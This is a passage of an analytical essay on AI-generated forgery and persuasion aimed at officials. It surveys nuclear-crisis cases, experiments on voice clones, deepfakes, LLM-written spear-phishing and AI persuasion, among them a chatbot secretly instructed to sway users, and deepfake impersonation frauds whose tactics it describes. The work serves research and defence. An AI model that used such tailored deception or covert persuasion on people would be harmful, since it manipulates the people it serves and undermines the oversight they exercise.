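Dumbacher recommends keeping AI out of nuclear early warning and telling policymakers when intelligence is machine-generated. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already labels such intelligence. Presidents could also be required to consult congressional leaders before a first strike, or to wait a set period while intelligence officers validate the information behind it. Dumbacher thinks accuracy should come before speed because the United States could still retaliate after absorbing an attack.

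The waiting period is the best of these proposals because it would help against any forged evidence, whether or not AI was used to make it. But it would help only if officials could use the time to find a source that the forger has not reached. Delay may also calm a nuclear crisis by leaving time for diplomacy, as a panellist argued at a February 2026 meeting summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

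### The "dirty bomb" claims of October 2022

In late October 2022, Russia accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Russia was losing ground, and about 25,000 of its troops risked being trapped on the west bank of the Dnipro river. CSIS's *Six Days in October* follows the accusations day by day.

On 23 October, Russian state media reported that the bomb was nearly ready, and Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu phoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts to warn them. The United States, Britain and France quickly called the allegation "transparently false". The next day Russia's top general phoned his American and British counterparts, and another officer said that Russian forces were preparing to operate in a radioactive environment. Putin repeated the claim on 26 October, the day he oversaw an annual nuclear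 drill. The warnings stopped abruptly after 28 October.

There was never any evidence for Russia's "dirty bomb" claim, which Bunn (2022) set out to debunk in detail in *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated*. An online encyclopedia article, *Nuclear risk during the Russo-Ukrainian war (2022–present)*, says that an International Atomic Energy Agency investigation also refuted the claim. Drollette's summary of research by Polina Sinovets says that Putin used deepfakes in the disinformation campaign, but the CSIS account mentions only news reports, phone calls, letters, briefings and speeches. Even if deepfakes played a part, the campaign did not depend on advanced AI.

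Authentication would have been useless here, because the caller really was Shoigu, on a channel that defence ministers use for serious matters.

None of the three Western governments believed the allegation, but it still frightened them. The United States had already obtained intelligence about Russian discussions of nuclear use, and Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports growing concern among Western officials that Putin was preparing a false-flag operation, an attack that Russia would stage and blame on Ukraine. The officials took the false allegation as a sign that Russia might do this. When asked whether that was the plan, President Joe Biden said he didn't know.

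CSIS still considers the purpose unclear and lists five possible explanations: preparation for nuclear use, a veiled threat, a message to the Russian public, a distraction, or a sincere belief. It finds that preparation and sincere belief both fit much of the evidence. If the belief was sincere, Russia's leaders were the ones deceived, perhaps because of flawed intelligence, and Western governments that treated the calls as a cynical trick misread them. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) summarises the much more alarming view of Sinovets, who thinks the world came very close to a second Cuban Missile Crisis. That is hard to establish because nobody outside the Kremlin knows the campaign's purpose.

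The case shows that a government can cause a nuclear scare with a few phone calls, but it is weaker evidence about what AI would add. Faked laboratory footage or faked recordings of intercepted conversations might have made the claim harder to dismiss, but they would also have given Western analysts something specific to disprove.

### What sceptics dispute and what they concede

Sceptics point out that a nuclear decision does not depend on one video. Shanahan, though worried about AI, describes the decision as the intended result of a complex process that draws on many connected systems. A false report of missiles in flight would have to match data from infrared satellites and ground radars, which social media accounts cannot influence. Most false content online, even when millions of people see it, never reaches anyone in a position to act on it, partly because staff and analysts discard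 a great deal first.

An episode from March 2026, during the war with Iran, gives the sceptics some support. Trump saw a video of the USS Abraham Lincoln on fire. Coast FM's *Trump fooled by fake AI video* reports that he phoned his generals, who told him it was fake. He called it his "first glimpse of AI", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026). The story comes from Trump himself, but if it is accurate, the fake reached the president directly, as Dumbacher feared, and one phone call was enough to correct it. This fake was also easy to check, because the US Navy could confirm the condition of its own ship.

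AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) disputes a different claim, that governments will let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. It argues that leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives or follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. There is no data from real nuclear wars to train such a system on, and an enemy might manipulate its inputs. US law also calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions.

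This is persuasive, but it doesn't answer Lin or Dumbacher, who worry mainly about a human decision based on false information. The essay largely agrees with them about that. It says deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them. It also predicts that hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre around sensors, will leave leaders under 10 minutes to make a decision, down from roughly 15 to 30. Leaders under that pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear.

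The sceptics' point about sensors does not apply to lies about an enemy's intentions. Several agencies may seem to confirm a report when they all relied on the same forged recording. In a slow crisis, the president also has time to see a lot of material that no analyst has checked.

### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how a forger can affect the value of evidence. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given week is 1 in 1,000. One piece of evidence, perhaps an intercepted recording of an enemy commander ordering the attack, appears in 90% of real attacks. It also appears by accident or misunderstanding in 1 of every 10,000 weeks without an attack.

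In a million such weeks there would be 1,000 attacks, and the recording would appear in 900 of them. It would also appear in about 100 of the 999,000 quiet weeks. Of the 1,000 or so times that someone heard it, 900 would be real, so a decision-maker who heard it should be about 90% sure of an attack. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

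(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.90

Now suppose a forger can make the recording appear in 1 of every 100 quiet weeks. It would then appear in about 9,990 quiet weeks, but still in only 900 real attacks. A decision-maker who heard it should be only about 8% sure that an attack was real, even if the recording sounded the same as before.

| Situation | Chance of attack beforehand | How often the recording appears in quiet weeks | Belief after hearing it |
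|---|---|---|---|
| No forger | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| Active forger | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 8% |
| Forger who rarely gets through | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 82% |
| Active forger during a severe crisis | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 91% |

An informed decision-maker should therefore give less weight to evidence that someone could have forged. One who has never considered forgery will still be 90% sure, and may act on a recording that justifies only 8% confidence. But how much less weight to give it depends on how often forgeries get through. The 1 in 100 figure has to include the chance that somebody tries, produces a good fake, and gets it past everyone who might stop it. If the sceptics are right that this is very rare, the recording remains strong evidence. Much of their disagreement with Lin and Dumbacher is in effect about how rare it is, which nobody has measured.

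In a severe crisis, even a decision-maker who makes the full discount would be 91% sure of an attack, because one already seemed fairly likely. A patient forger would wait for such a crisis. A manipulator could get a similar result without one by spending months persuading the target that the enemy was about to attack.

The discount also applies to true warnings. In the second row of the table, the 900 recordings from real attacks warrant the same 8% probability as the forgeries, so a decision-maker who acted only when an attack was more likely than not would ignore all of them. Merely knowing that a forger exists could therefore make a government slower to react to a real attack. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a related effect, the "liar's dividend", in which people dismiss genuine evidence of wartime abuses as fake. Shanahan warns that trusting gut instinct over machine reports could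 be as disastrous as trusting machines too much.

An 8% probability of an attack is still about 80 times the original risk, which is ample reason to look for more evidence. Suppose a separate sensor, which the forger cannot influence, gives a warning in 90% of real attacks and in 1 of every 100 quiet weeks. If both the recording and the sensor indicate an attack, and their errors are unrelated, the probability rises from 8% to about 89%. If the forger can also fake the sensor's warning every time, the probability stays at about 8%.

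## What experiments show about resisting tailored deception

How often a forgery succeeds depends partly on the person who receives it. Trying to deceive a missile crew on duty would be too dangerous an experiment, so researchers study parts of the problem separately, mostly with paid volunteers. Some test whether people can tell that a voice or face is synthetic. Others measure whether personal details make a message more effective, or how far an AI system can change someone's opinion.

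### Cloned voices

A fake supervisor who phones a control room needs a voice that the operator will accept. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial tool to clone the voices of 220 people from their answers to two prompts. Without mentioning AI, they played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both.

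When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, the typical listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for two different people with similar voices, so the clones fooled listeners who could usually tell similar voices apart.

Another 300 listeners, who knew that some voices were synthetic, judged one clip at a time. They recognised 61% of the clones as AI, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but also mistook about a third of the real voices for AI.

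With error rates like these, a listener's suspicion is almost useless as a filter. If one in every 1,000 calls to a control room came from a cloned voice, and staff judged voices as well as these listeners did, then in a million calls they would suspect about 608 of the 1,000 clones and about 326,000 genuine callers. Only about one suspicion in 540 would be correct. Even if half the calls were fake, a voice that sounded synthetic would have only a 65% chance of being fake, and one that sounded real would still have a 37% chance.

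The clips averaged about five seconds. Listeners were better at spotting clones in longer clips, so clones might be easier to spot in a long phone call. But other experiments are no more encouraging. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, made each clone from about four minutes of speech and found that clones could sound as real as human recordings. Only 50 people took part, and the researchers had removed breaths and clicks from every recording, which may have taken away some clues. Listeners also rated the clones as more dominant than the human voices, which could help someone giving a false order.

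*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reused those voices and added photographs of faces. Its 172 participants, aged 18 to 30, judged 65% of the faces correctly but only 54% of the voices. People who did well with faces were hardly any better than others with voices. Confidence was somewhat related to accuracy for faces but not for voices, so an employee who is sure a caller is genuine is no more likely to be right than one who has doubts.

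These participants knew that some of the faces and voices were fake, and they still tended to answer "real". Ivory and colleagues expect people to be worse at detecting fakes in daily life, because someone answering an ordinary work call hasn't been warned.

### Faces on video

People do somewhat better with video. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 adults aged 21 to 40 watched two real clips and two deepfakes of public figures, with sound. They judged 79% of the real clips and 72% of the deepfakes correctly, and were equally confident about both. Most said they had combined what they saw and heard with what they knew about the speaker, but using several kinds of clue did not significantly improve their chances of catching a deepfake. The clips came from YouTube and other public sites, so nobody had made them to deceive these particular viewers.

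Knowing the person in a video might help viewers spot a deepfake. Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, tested this with 24 people, who each watched 104 silent clips lasting about 13 seconds. Some clips showed celebrities the viewers already knew, and others showed actors the viewers had seen only in a short introductory video. They said whether each clip showed the named person, and a "yes" to a deepfake counted as a successful deception. The viewers' brain activity and eye movements did not differ significantly between real clips and deepfakes.

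The paper reports that viewers were 81% accurate overall and accepted 27% of the clips that the researchers classed as fake. Both figures include genuine footage of look-alikes, which the researchers used as a comparison. The percentages imply that look-alikes made up seven of the 52 "fakes". Viewers rarely accepted these, so the 27% figure understates how often they accepted deepfakes, which was about 30% of the time.

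| Person in the clip | Fakes accepted | Genuine clips rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar celebrity | 31.9% | 9.6% | 79.2% |
| Briefly introduced actor | 20.4% | 28.2% | 75.7% |
| Look-alike (counted as a fake) | 7.7% | 1.8% | 95.2% |
| All clips | 26.7% | 11.8% | 80.8% |

Familiarity with the person shown made viewers more likely to judge a clip genuine. They accepted more deepfakes of familiar people but rejected far fewer genuine clips of them, so their accuracy (the average of their success rates on fakes and on genuine clips) was slightly higher for familiar people.

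Signal detection theory separates that readiness from the ability to tell real from fake. It measures the ability as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of genuine clips accepted, F is the share of fakes accepted, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The table's figures give a d′ of about 1.8 for familiar people and 1.4 for briefly introduced ones, so viewers told real from fake better when the person was familiar. A deceiver would still prefer to imitate someone familiar, because the deceiver only needs the target to accept the fake.

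In one place, the paper gives a 32% false-acceptance rate alongside 23% accuracy for the hardest deepfakes of familiar people. Viewers who caught only 23% of those clips must have accepted 77%, so the 32% cannot refer to the same clips. It matches the rate for all the familiar-face deepfakes. Accuracy on the hardest clips is also low partly because the researchers classed clips as hard when viewers did badly on them.

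The experiment had only 24 viewers and no sound, so it is weak evidence about a live video call. Many of the deepfakes also came from a collection published in 2020, and newer ones are probably more convincing.

Fakes of celebrities' faces are also a poor test of whether people would detect a fake of a colleague. Someone who speaks to a supervisor every day knows how they talk and what they would normally ask for. Barrington and colleagues cite a large study in which people distinguished real political speeches from fabricated ones at least 80% of the time, and note that most listeners know such speakers well. This suggests that people who know a speaker well may detect fakes better than strangers do, perhaps because they notice words that are out of character. But none of these experiments used fakes of people the participants knew personally, so we can only guess how much familiarity would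 help a control-room operator.

### Messages with personal details

Phishing messages try to trick people into opening a link or giving up a password, and spear phishing tailors the message to its target. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 employed Americans about their jobs and had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write each of them eight spear-phishing emails. The least personal emails mentioned only the employer. The second level added the person's name and job title, the third their duties, and the fourth a coworker and a shared project. Participants knew every message was simulated phishing and said what they would do with it.

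The share who said they would open the link was 32% at the lowest level, 36% at both middle levels and 43% at the highest. In a model that treats the levels as equal steps, the odds rose by 28% per level, which would take a probability of 33% to only 39%. But the steps were not really equal, because only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest. The coworker and the project may explain this difference, but Francia and colleagues added them together, so their separate effects are unknown.

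Personal details could also backfire. About a third of participants' comments on them were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One person rejected a message about lesson plans because their job didn't involve any. Of 62 comments about how a message was sent, 58 were negative, often because a real request would have come by phone or workplace chat. A deceiver needs to know how colleagues contact one another and what they are working on.

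The effect on reporting may matter more to an organisation than the effect on clicking, because reporting a message can protect everyone else who receives something similar, while deleting it protects only one person. Among responses other than choosing the link, reporting the message fell from 37% at the lowest level to 28% at the highest, while deleting it rose from 14% to 20%.

Early reporting is especially important for jobs that thousands of people hold. Suppose a deceiver approaches 300 control-room operators, and each independently has a 1% chance of being fooled. The chance that at least one is fooled is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An early report could cut that chance sharply if it reached the other operators.

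Francia and colleagues measured intentions in a survey, where clicking had no consequences. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) measured actual clicks among 101 people in four groups. The click rate was 12% for control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI produced without help, and 56% for AI emails with some human involvement. The AI tool built an accurate profile of the target in 88% of cases.

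If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 25 people, and a rate of 54% could be off by about 20 percentage points either way. That margin is too wide to show whether AI or the experts did better. The gap between the AI emails and the control emails is too large to be due to chance, though it may reflect better writing as well as personal details. This gap supports the claim that AI lets people without an expert's skill attempt this kind of deception.

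*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger field experiment, with about 7,700 participants. The researchers started with only an email address, searched the web for information about its owner, and used a language model to write a tailored message. According to Phishing Tackle, a security company, personalized messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each.

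The tripling is a second-hand figure from a company with a commercial interest in phishing, and a ratio does not show how many people clicked. Still, a field experiment of this size is better evidence of real behaviour than a survey whose participants know the messages are fake. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, advises organisations to assume that personalized phishing will eventually compromise some accounts.

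Click rates probably overstate how many people would carry out a grave request, because opening a link takes a second and seems harmless, while cutting off a city's electricity is a conspicuous act that colleagues will ask about. Still, one careless click could give an attacker access to the account of a colleague whom the real target trusts.

### Changing someone's mind in conversation

Manipulation requires more than getting the target to click, because the target has to come to want the action. The strongest evidence that AI can change people's views comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, 6,923 people held almost 19,000 text conversations with a human or an AI system. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policies, and participants rated their agreement from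 0 to 100 before and after.

The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people they competed against. They beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, but were still 4.1 points behind in the next experiment.

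The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its conversations contained about 37 factual claims without the limits, compared with about 12 with them. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

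That correlation cannot show exactly why more claims persuade. The restriction is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned it at random, but it changed speed and length as well as the number of claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. An official who asks a deceptive AI system for its reasons may therefore get a long list of false ones and find it convincing.

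The effect of persuasion also went beyond answers on a questionnaire. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence. However, donating less than a pound is very different from leaking a model's weights.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would limit a slow campaign of manipulation, because the manipulator would have to keep coming back, but it doesn't protect a target who acts within minutes of the conversation.

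These participants had agreed to a conversation about a particular policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has a hidden aim during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot during that time and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

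The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues translate these effects into shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a specific proposal.

One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was trying to influence never saw a mention. Rarity explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the hidden arguments, and people whose conversations offered more openings for them were no more persuaded. The chatbot's hidden arguments usually totaled about 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 when it argued openly.

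A chatbot with a hidden aim can still persuade people. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to present it favourably. The conversations shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and much of the shift remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion seems to work better when people are already discussing the subject at length.

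An intelligence analyst who asks an AI assistant about the same country every day would give a manipulated assistant far more chances to persuade than ordinary users gave the chatbot, and it could answer with full arguments instead of passing remarks. But the users in the eight-week campaign were slightly more likely than others to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. An analyst who knows the subject well might notice the bias sooner.

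### Does knowing the target make AI more persuasive?

The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments persuaded people mainly by supplying information, and their instructions did not rely on a profile of each participant. Studies that isolate the effect of using personal information have had mixed results.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts gave GPT-4 personal and political details about some of their 8,587 participants. The tailored messages were no more persuasive than the others. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people, found that how developers trained and instructed a model mattered more than personalization. But in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues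 found that basic facts about an opponent helped GPT-4 out-argue people in online debates. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage.

The effect of targeting may also depend on the topic. Velez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which targeted and untargeted messages both moved opinion on basic income, but only targeted ones clearly moved opinion on an immigration policy.

Personal details seem to help more in phishing. Besides their own results, Francia and colleagues describe an experiment called SpearSim, in which people who knew more about their targets deceived more of them with phishing messages. This is consistent with the persuasion studies because phishers and political persuaders use personal details differently. A persuader uses someone's age or party to choose an argument, and a good general argument may work almost as well. But a phisher who uses a coworker's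 name to make a false story believable can't replace it with a general fact.

Personalization therefore probably helps a forged order or forged evidence more than it helps an argument about policy, with long-term manipulation somewhere in between. None of these experiments gave an AI system months of someone's private messages, which would reveal much more about their fears and loyalties than their age or political party does.

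### Would trained officials do better?

Unlike the volunteers, officials know their subject, follow set procedures, and can often ask a colleague. There is some evidence that knowledge helps. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the policy and 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference is modest, and it concerns AI's lead over people, not its total effect. In Francia and colleagues' survey, neither previous experience of phishing nor confidence in spotting it reliably predicted people's responses, though 180 participants may be too few to detect a small difference.

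Better evidence about professionals comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence. The FirstEnergy operators showed something like it in 2003, when they trusted their silent alarms over callers who reported a problem. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that it persists despite training or instructions.

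Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator for *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998). An automated message falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Most of the pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. This is closer to the problem of a deceived official than any of the deepfake studies, because trained people took a serious action because of one false report, despite contrary evidence in front of them. But the fault was simulated, and the false report was not tailored to what a particular pilot would believe.

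There is less evidence from national security. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those with the most knowledge were more careful. The task was based on military work, but the participants were members of the public.

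The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, recreates the pressure of a nuclear decision more closely. It puts the user in the president's place during an apparent missile attack, with about 15 minutes to choose a response. The simulation is useful for studying how people respond to a warning. To learn how well they resist forgery, researchers would also have to vary whether the evidence was genuine and give users some way to check it.

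Time pressure may only slightly reduce people's ability to spot a fake by eye. Ivory and colleagues' participants saw each face for less than three seconds and still did better than chance, and the researchers suspect that looking for longer would not have helped much. In Arisoy and colleagues' experiment, viewers took longer over their wrong answers than their right ones, probably because the clips they got wrong were harder. A deadline mostly takes away the chance to call someone back or check another source, and nearly all of these experiments ruled that out already. The volunteers' error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an official who has time to make a phone call, and makes it, would be fooled.

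None of the experiments on synthetic media, tailored messages or AI persuasion described here specifically recruited heads of government, missile crews, warning officers, grid operators, central bankers or AI engineers with access to model weights. None combined a familiar voice, accurate personal details and matching false data in a single attempt, as the fake supervisor does. Multiplying the experiments' separate success rates would not give the success rate of such an attempt, because each part could make the others more believable, or one mistake could expose them all.

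Grid operators would be among the easiest of these groups to test, because they already train on simulators, where a wrong order harms nobody. Researchers could call operators in a supervisor's cloned voice to make a request, and give only some of them false readings that support it. The most useful result would be how many operators checked with someone else before they acted.

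## Recorded attempts on officials, executives and maintainers

Criminals have tried rough versions of that experiment on people at work, with real money at stake. The evidence from these attempts is less reliable than an experiment's because it comes from police summaries, company statements and reporters' unnamed sources, and mostly covers attempts that somebody noticed.

### Imitated bosses

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received an email that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It invited him to a video meeting about confidential transactions, where he saw what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee set aside his early suspicions and made 15 transfers totaling $25.6 million, according to *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024). He discovered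 the fraud when he checked with head office.

Hong Kong police came to believe that the fraudsters had prepared the deepfake video in advance from public recordings of the finance chief, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to legislators in June 2024 that does not name the company. On this account, the employee never interacted with the people on screen. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message.

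One question during the meeting might therefore have exposed them. A police inspector quoted in The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* said that subordinates don't usually interrupt a boss, and that fraudsters leave in a hurry so nobody can ask for clarification. Obedience probably mattered at least as much as the quality of the fakes.

Arup has confirmed that the fraudsters used fake voices and images, so the main facts are well supported. Rob Greig, its chief information officer, says in the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025) that nobody compromised the company's systems. The employee authorised the payments himself, so the banks were handling genuine instructions. Greig later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with free software, which took about 45 minutes and wasn't very convincing.

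In July 2024, a scammer phoned a Ferrari executive and conversed with him in an imitation of chief executive Benedetto Vigna's voice. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes the imitation as good, including Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using an unfamiliar number because the matter was confidential, and wanted help with a currency transaction for an acquisition. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical tone and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Bloomberg saw the WhatsApp messages that came before the call, but the account of the call comes from unnamed people, and Ferrari declined to comment.

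The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes a similar fraud almost day by day. On 24 March 2025, someone posing as a multinational's chief financial officer contacted one of its finance directors on WhatsApp about a restructuring. A supposed lawyer stressed secrecy, and the director signed a non-disclosure agreement. After a Zoom meeting with a deepfake of the chief executive, he sent more than $499,000. When the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million the next day, he became suspicious and alerted the bank. Most of the money he had sent had already left Singapore, but police there and in Hong Kong froze or seized all of it.

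*Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the largest recent case, which is still unproven. US prosecutors have accused three people of impersonating chief executives to staff, mostly in accounts departments. The fake executive allegedly asked the employee for help with a confidential deal and told them to contact a lawyer at a well-known firm, who was also an impostor. One of the accused allegedly kept a handwritten script for persuading victims not to talk to colleagues.

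Adding a lawyer is clever because an employee who calls one may feel they have checked the story, even though the deceiver controls both sources. Palmer (2026), in *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks*, notes it is unclear whether the accused used deepfakes for the lawyers or acted the part on the phone. The $129 million is a total across many companies. The largest loss Palmer lists was $11.5 million at a British financial technology firm, less than half of what Arup lost.

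### Imitated officials

In early 2025, fraudsters also impersonated Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto. They asked wealthy Italians, apparently in his voice, for money to free journalists supposedly kidnapped in the Middle East. The story was well timed, because Iran had released a detained Italian journalist only weeks earlier. ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) reports that the oil businessman Massimo Moratti paid about €1 million, while the families behind the drug company Menarini and the gunmaker Beretta complained to prosecutors but had not paid. ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025) reports that investigators later found nearly €1 million of Moratti's money in a Dutch account and blocked it.

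*Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) reports that fraudsters took $3.8 million from one man in 2026 with the help of a fake version of Singapore's prime minister on a Zoom call. In both cases the fraudsters impersonated officials but targeted people who had money and no public power.

In September 2024, US Senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a Zoom call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious when the caller asked out-of-character questions about the coming US election, Stars and Stripes (2024) reports. The caller also demanded to know whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, according to a Senate security notice quoted by Punchbowl News. The notice cited the fake's "technical sophistication and believability".

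Cardin confirmed that someone had deceived him into taking the call, and said he ended it once he realised. The details come from the notice and unnamed aides. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible, though Kuleba said he was "99 percent sure" it was Russian pranksters. The caller seems to have wanted a quotable answer, and Cardin could not have ordered a missile strike even if he had been fully deceived.

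Impostors had fooled officials on video calls before. David Cameron, then Britain's foreign secretary, took a call from someone posing as the former Ukrainian president Petro Poroshenko, and in 2022 several European mayors spoke to someone posing as the mayor of Kyiv. German public television later traced the images of the mayor to a real interview, so the impostors may have used edited footage instead of AI.

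In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that someone was imitating Susie Wiles, Donald Trump's chief of staff, in messages and calls to senators, governors and business executives. The impostor seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone. According to The Daily Beast, the impostor asked for a list of people Trump might pardon and for a cash transfer. The Journal's report, as quoted by Townhall, said some recipients became suspicious because the impostor asked questions about Trump that Wiles could have answered herself. The messages also had poor grammar, were more formal than hers and didn't come from her number.

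SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles* reports that the White House confirmed an investigation, but most of the story comes from the Journal's unnamed sources. Officials suspected that the voice was AI-generated but did not confirm it. The Independent reports that investigators did not think a foreign government was behind the impersonation.

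A month later, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted at least three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. These details come from a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. According to the cable, the impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the attempts failed and were "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*). How the department discovered them is not public.

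These attempts were probably not isolated, because the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes similar impersonations going back to at least 2023. The impostors typically start with a subject the target knows well, then quickly move the conversation to an encrypted app. They ask for money, identity documents, introductions, or a code that would give them the target's contact list. A stolen contact list shows the impostors whom to approach next and whose name those people would trust, so one careless reply can expose many other people.

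### Leaders who reacted to false images

In March 2026 Trump corrected one false belief by calling a general about the burning aircraft carrier, but he may then have become too sceptical. In the same remarks he said that Iran's explosive "kamikaze boats" did not exist. But Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Reuters had verified images of such boats, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra. According to Yeni Şafak, he also dismissed footage of burning buildings in Israel and the Gulf states as "all AI", though Iran had been attacking those countries with drones and missiles.

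The carrier footage may not have been AI-generated either. PolitiFact traced one of the circulating videos to June 2025 and cited another fact-checker's view that it might have come from a video game. It is unclear which video Trump saw. Iran's armed forces had also claimed to have "neutralized" the carrier, so the footage supported an official statement.

AI Frontiers mentions Pakistani leaders spreading AI-generated images but gives no examples. In one probable case, in May 2025, just after Pakistan's brief conflict with India, Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called Pakistan's air force the king of the skies. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn found that the front page behind this claim was fake, and it was apparently AI-generated. Dar's mistake was embarrassing but had little effect.

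A more alarming case did not involve AI. In December 2016, a false news article claimed that Israel's defence minister had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. The article named the wrong man as Israel's defence minister, but Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed the threat and warned from his own Twitter account that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said that the story was fictitious, and the matter ended there. Asif's response was only a tweet, and the two countries were not in a crisis with each other, but this is the closest of these cases to the danger that Dumbacher describes.

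### Pressure on software maintainers

Much of the world's software depends on free components that a few volunteers maintain. A maintainer decides which changes to accept and can often publish a new version without asking anyone.

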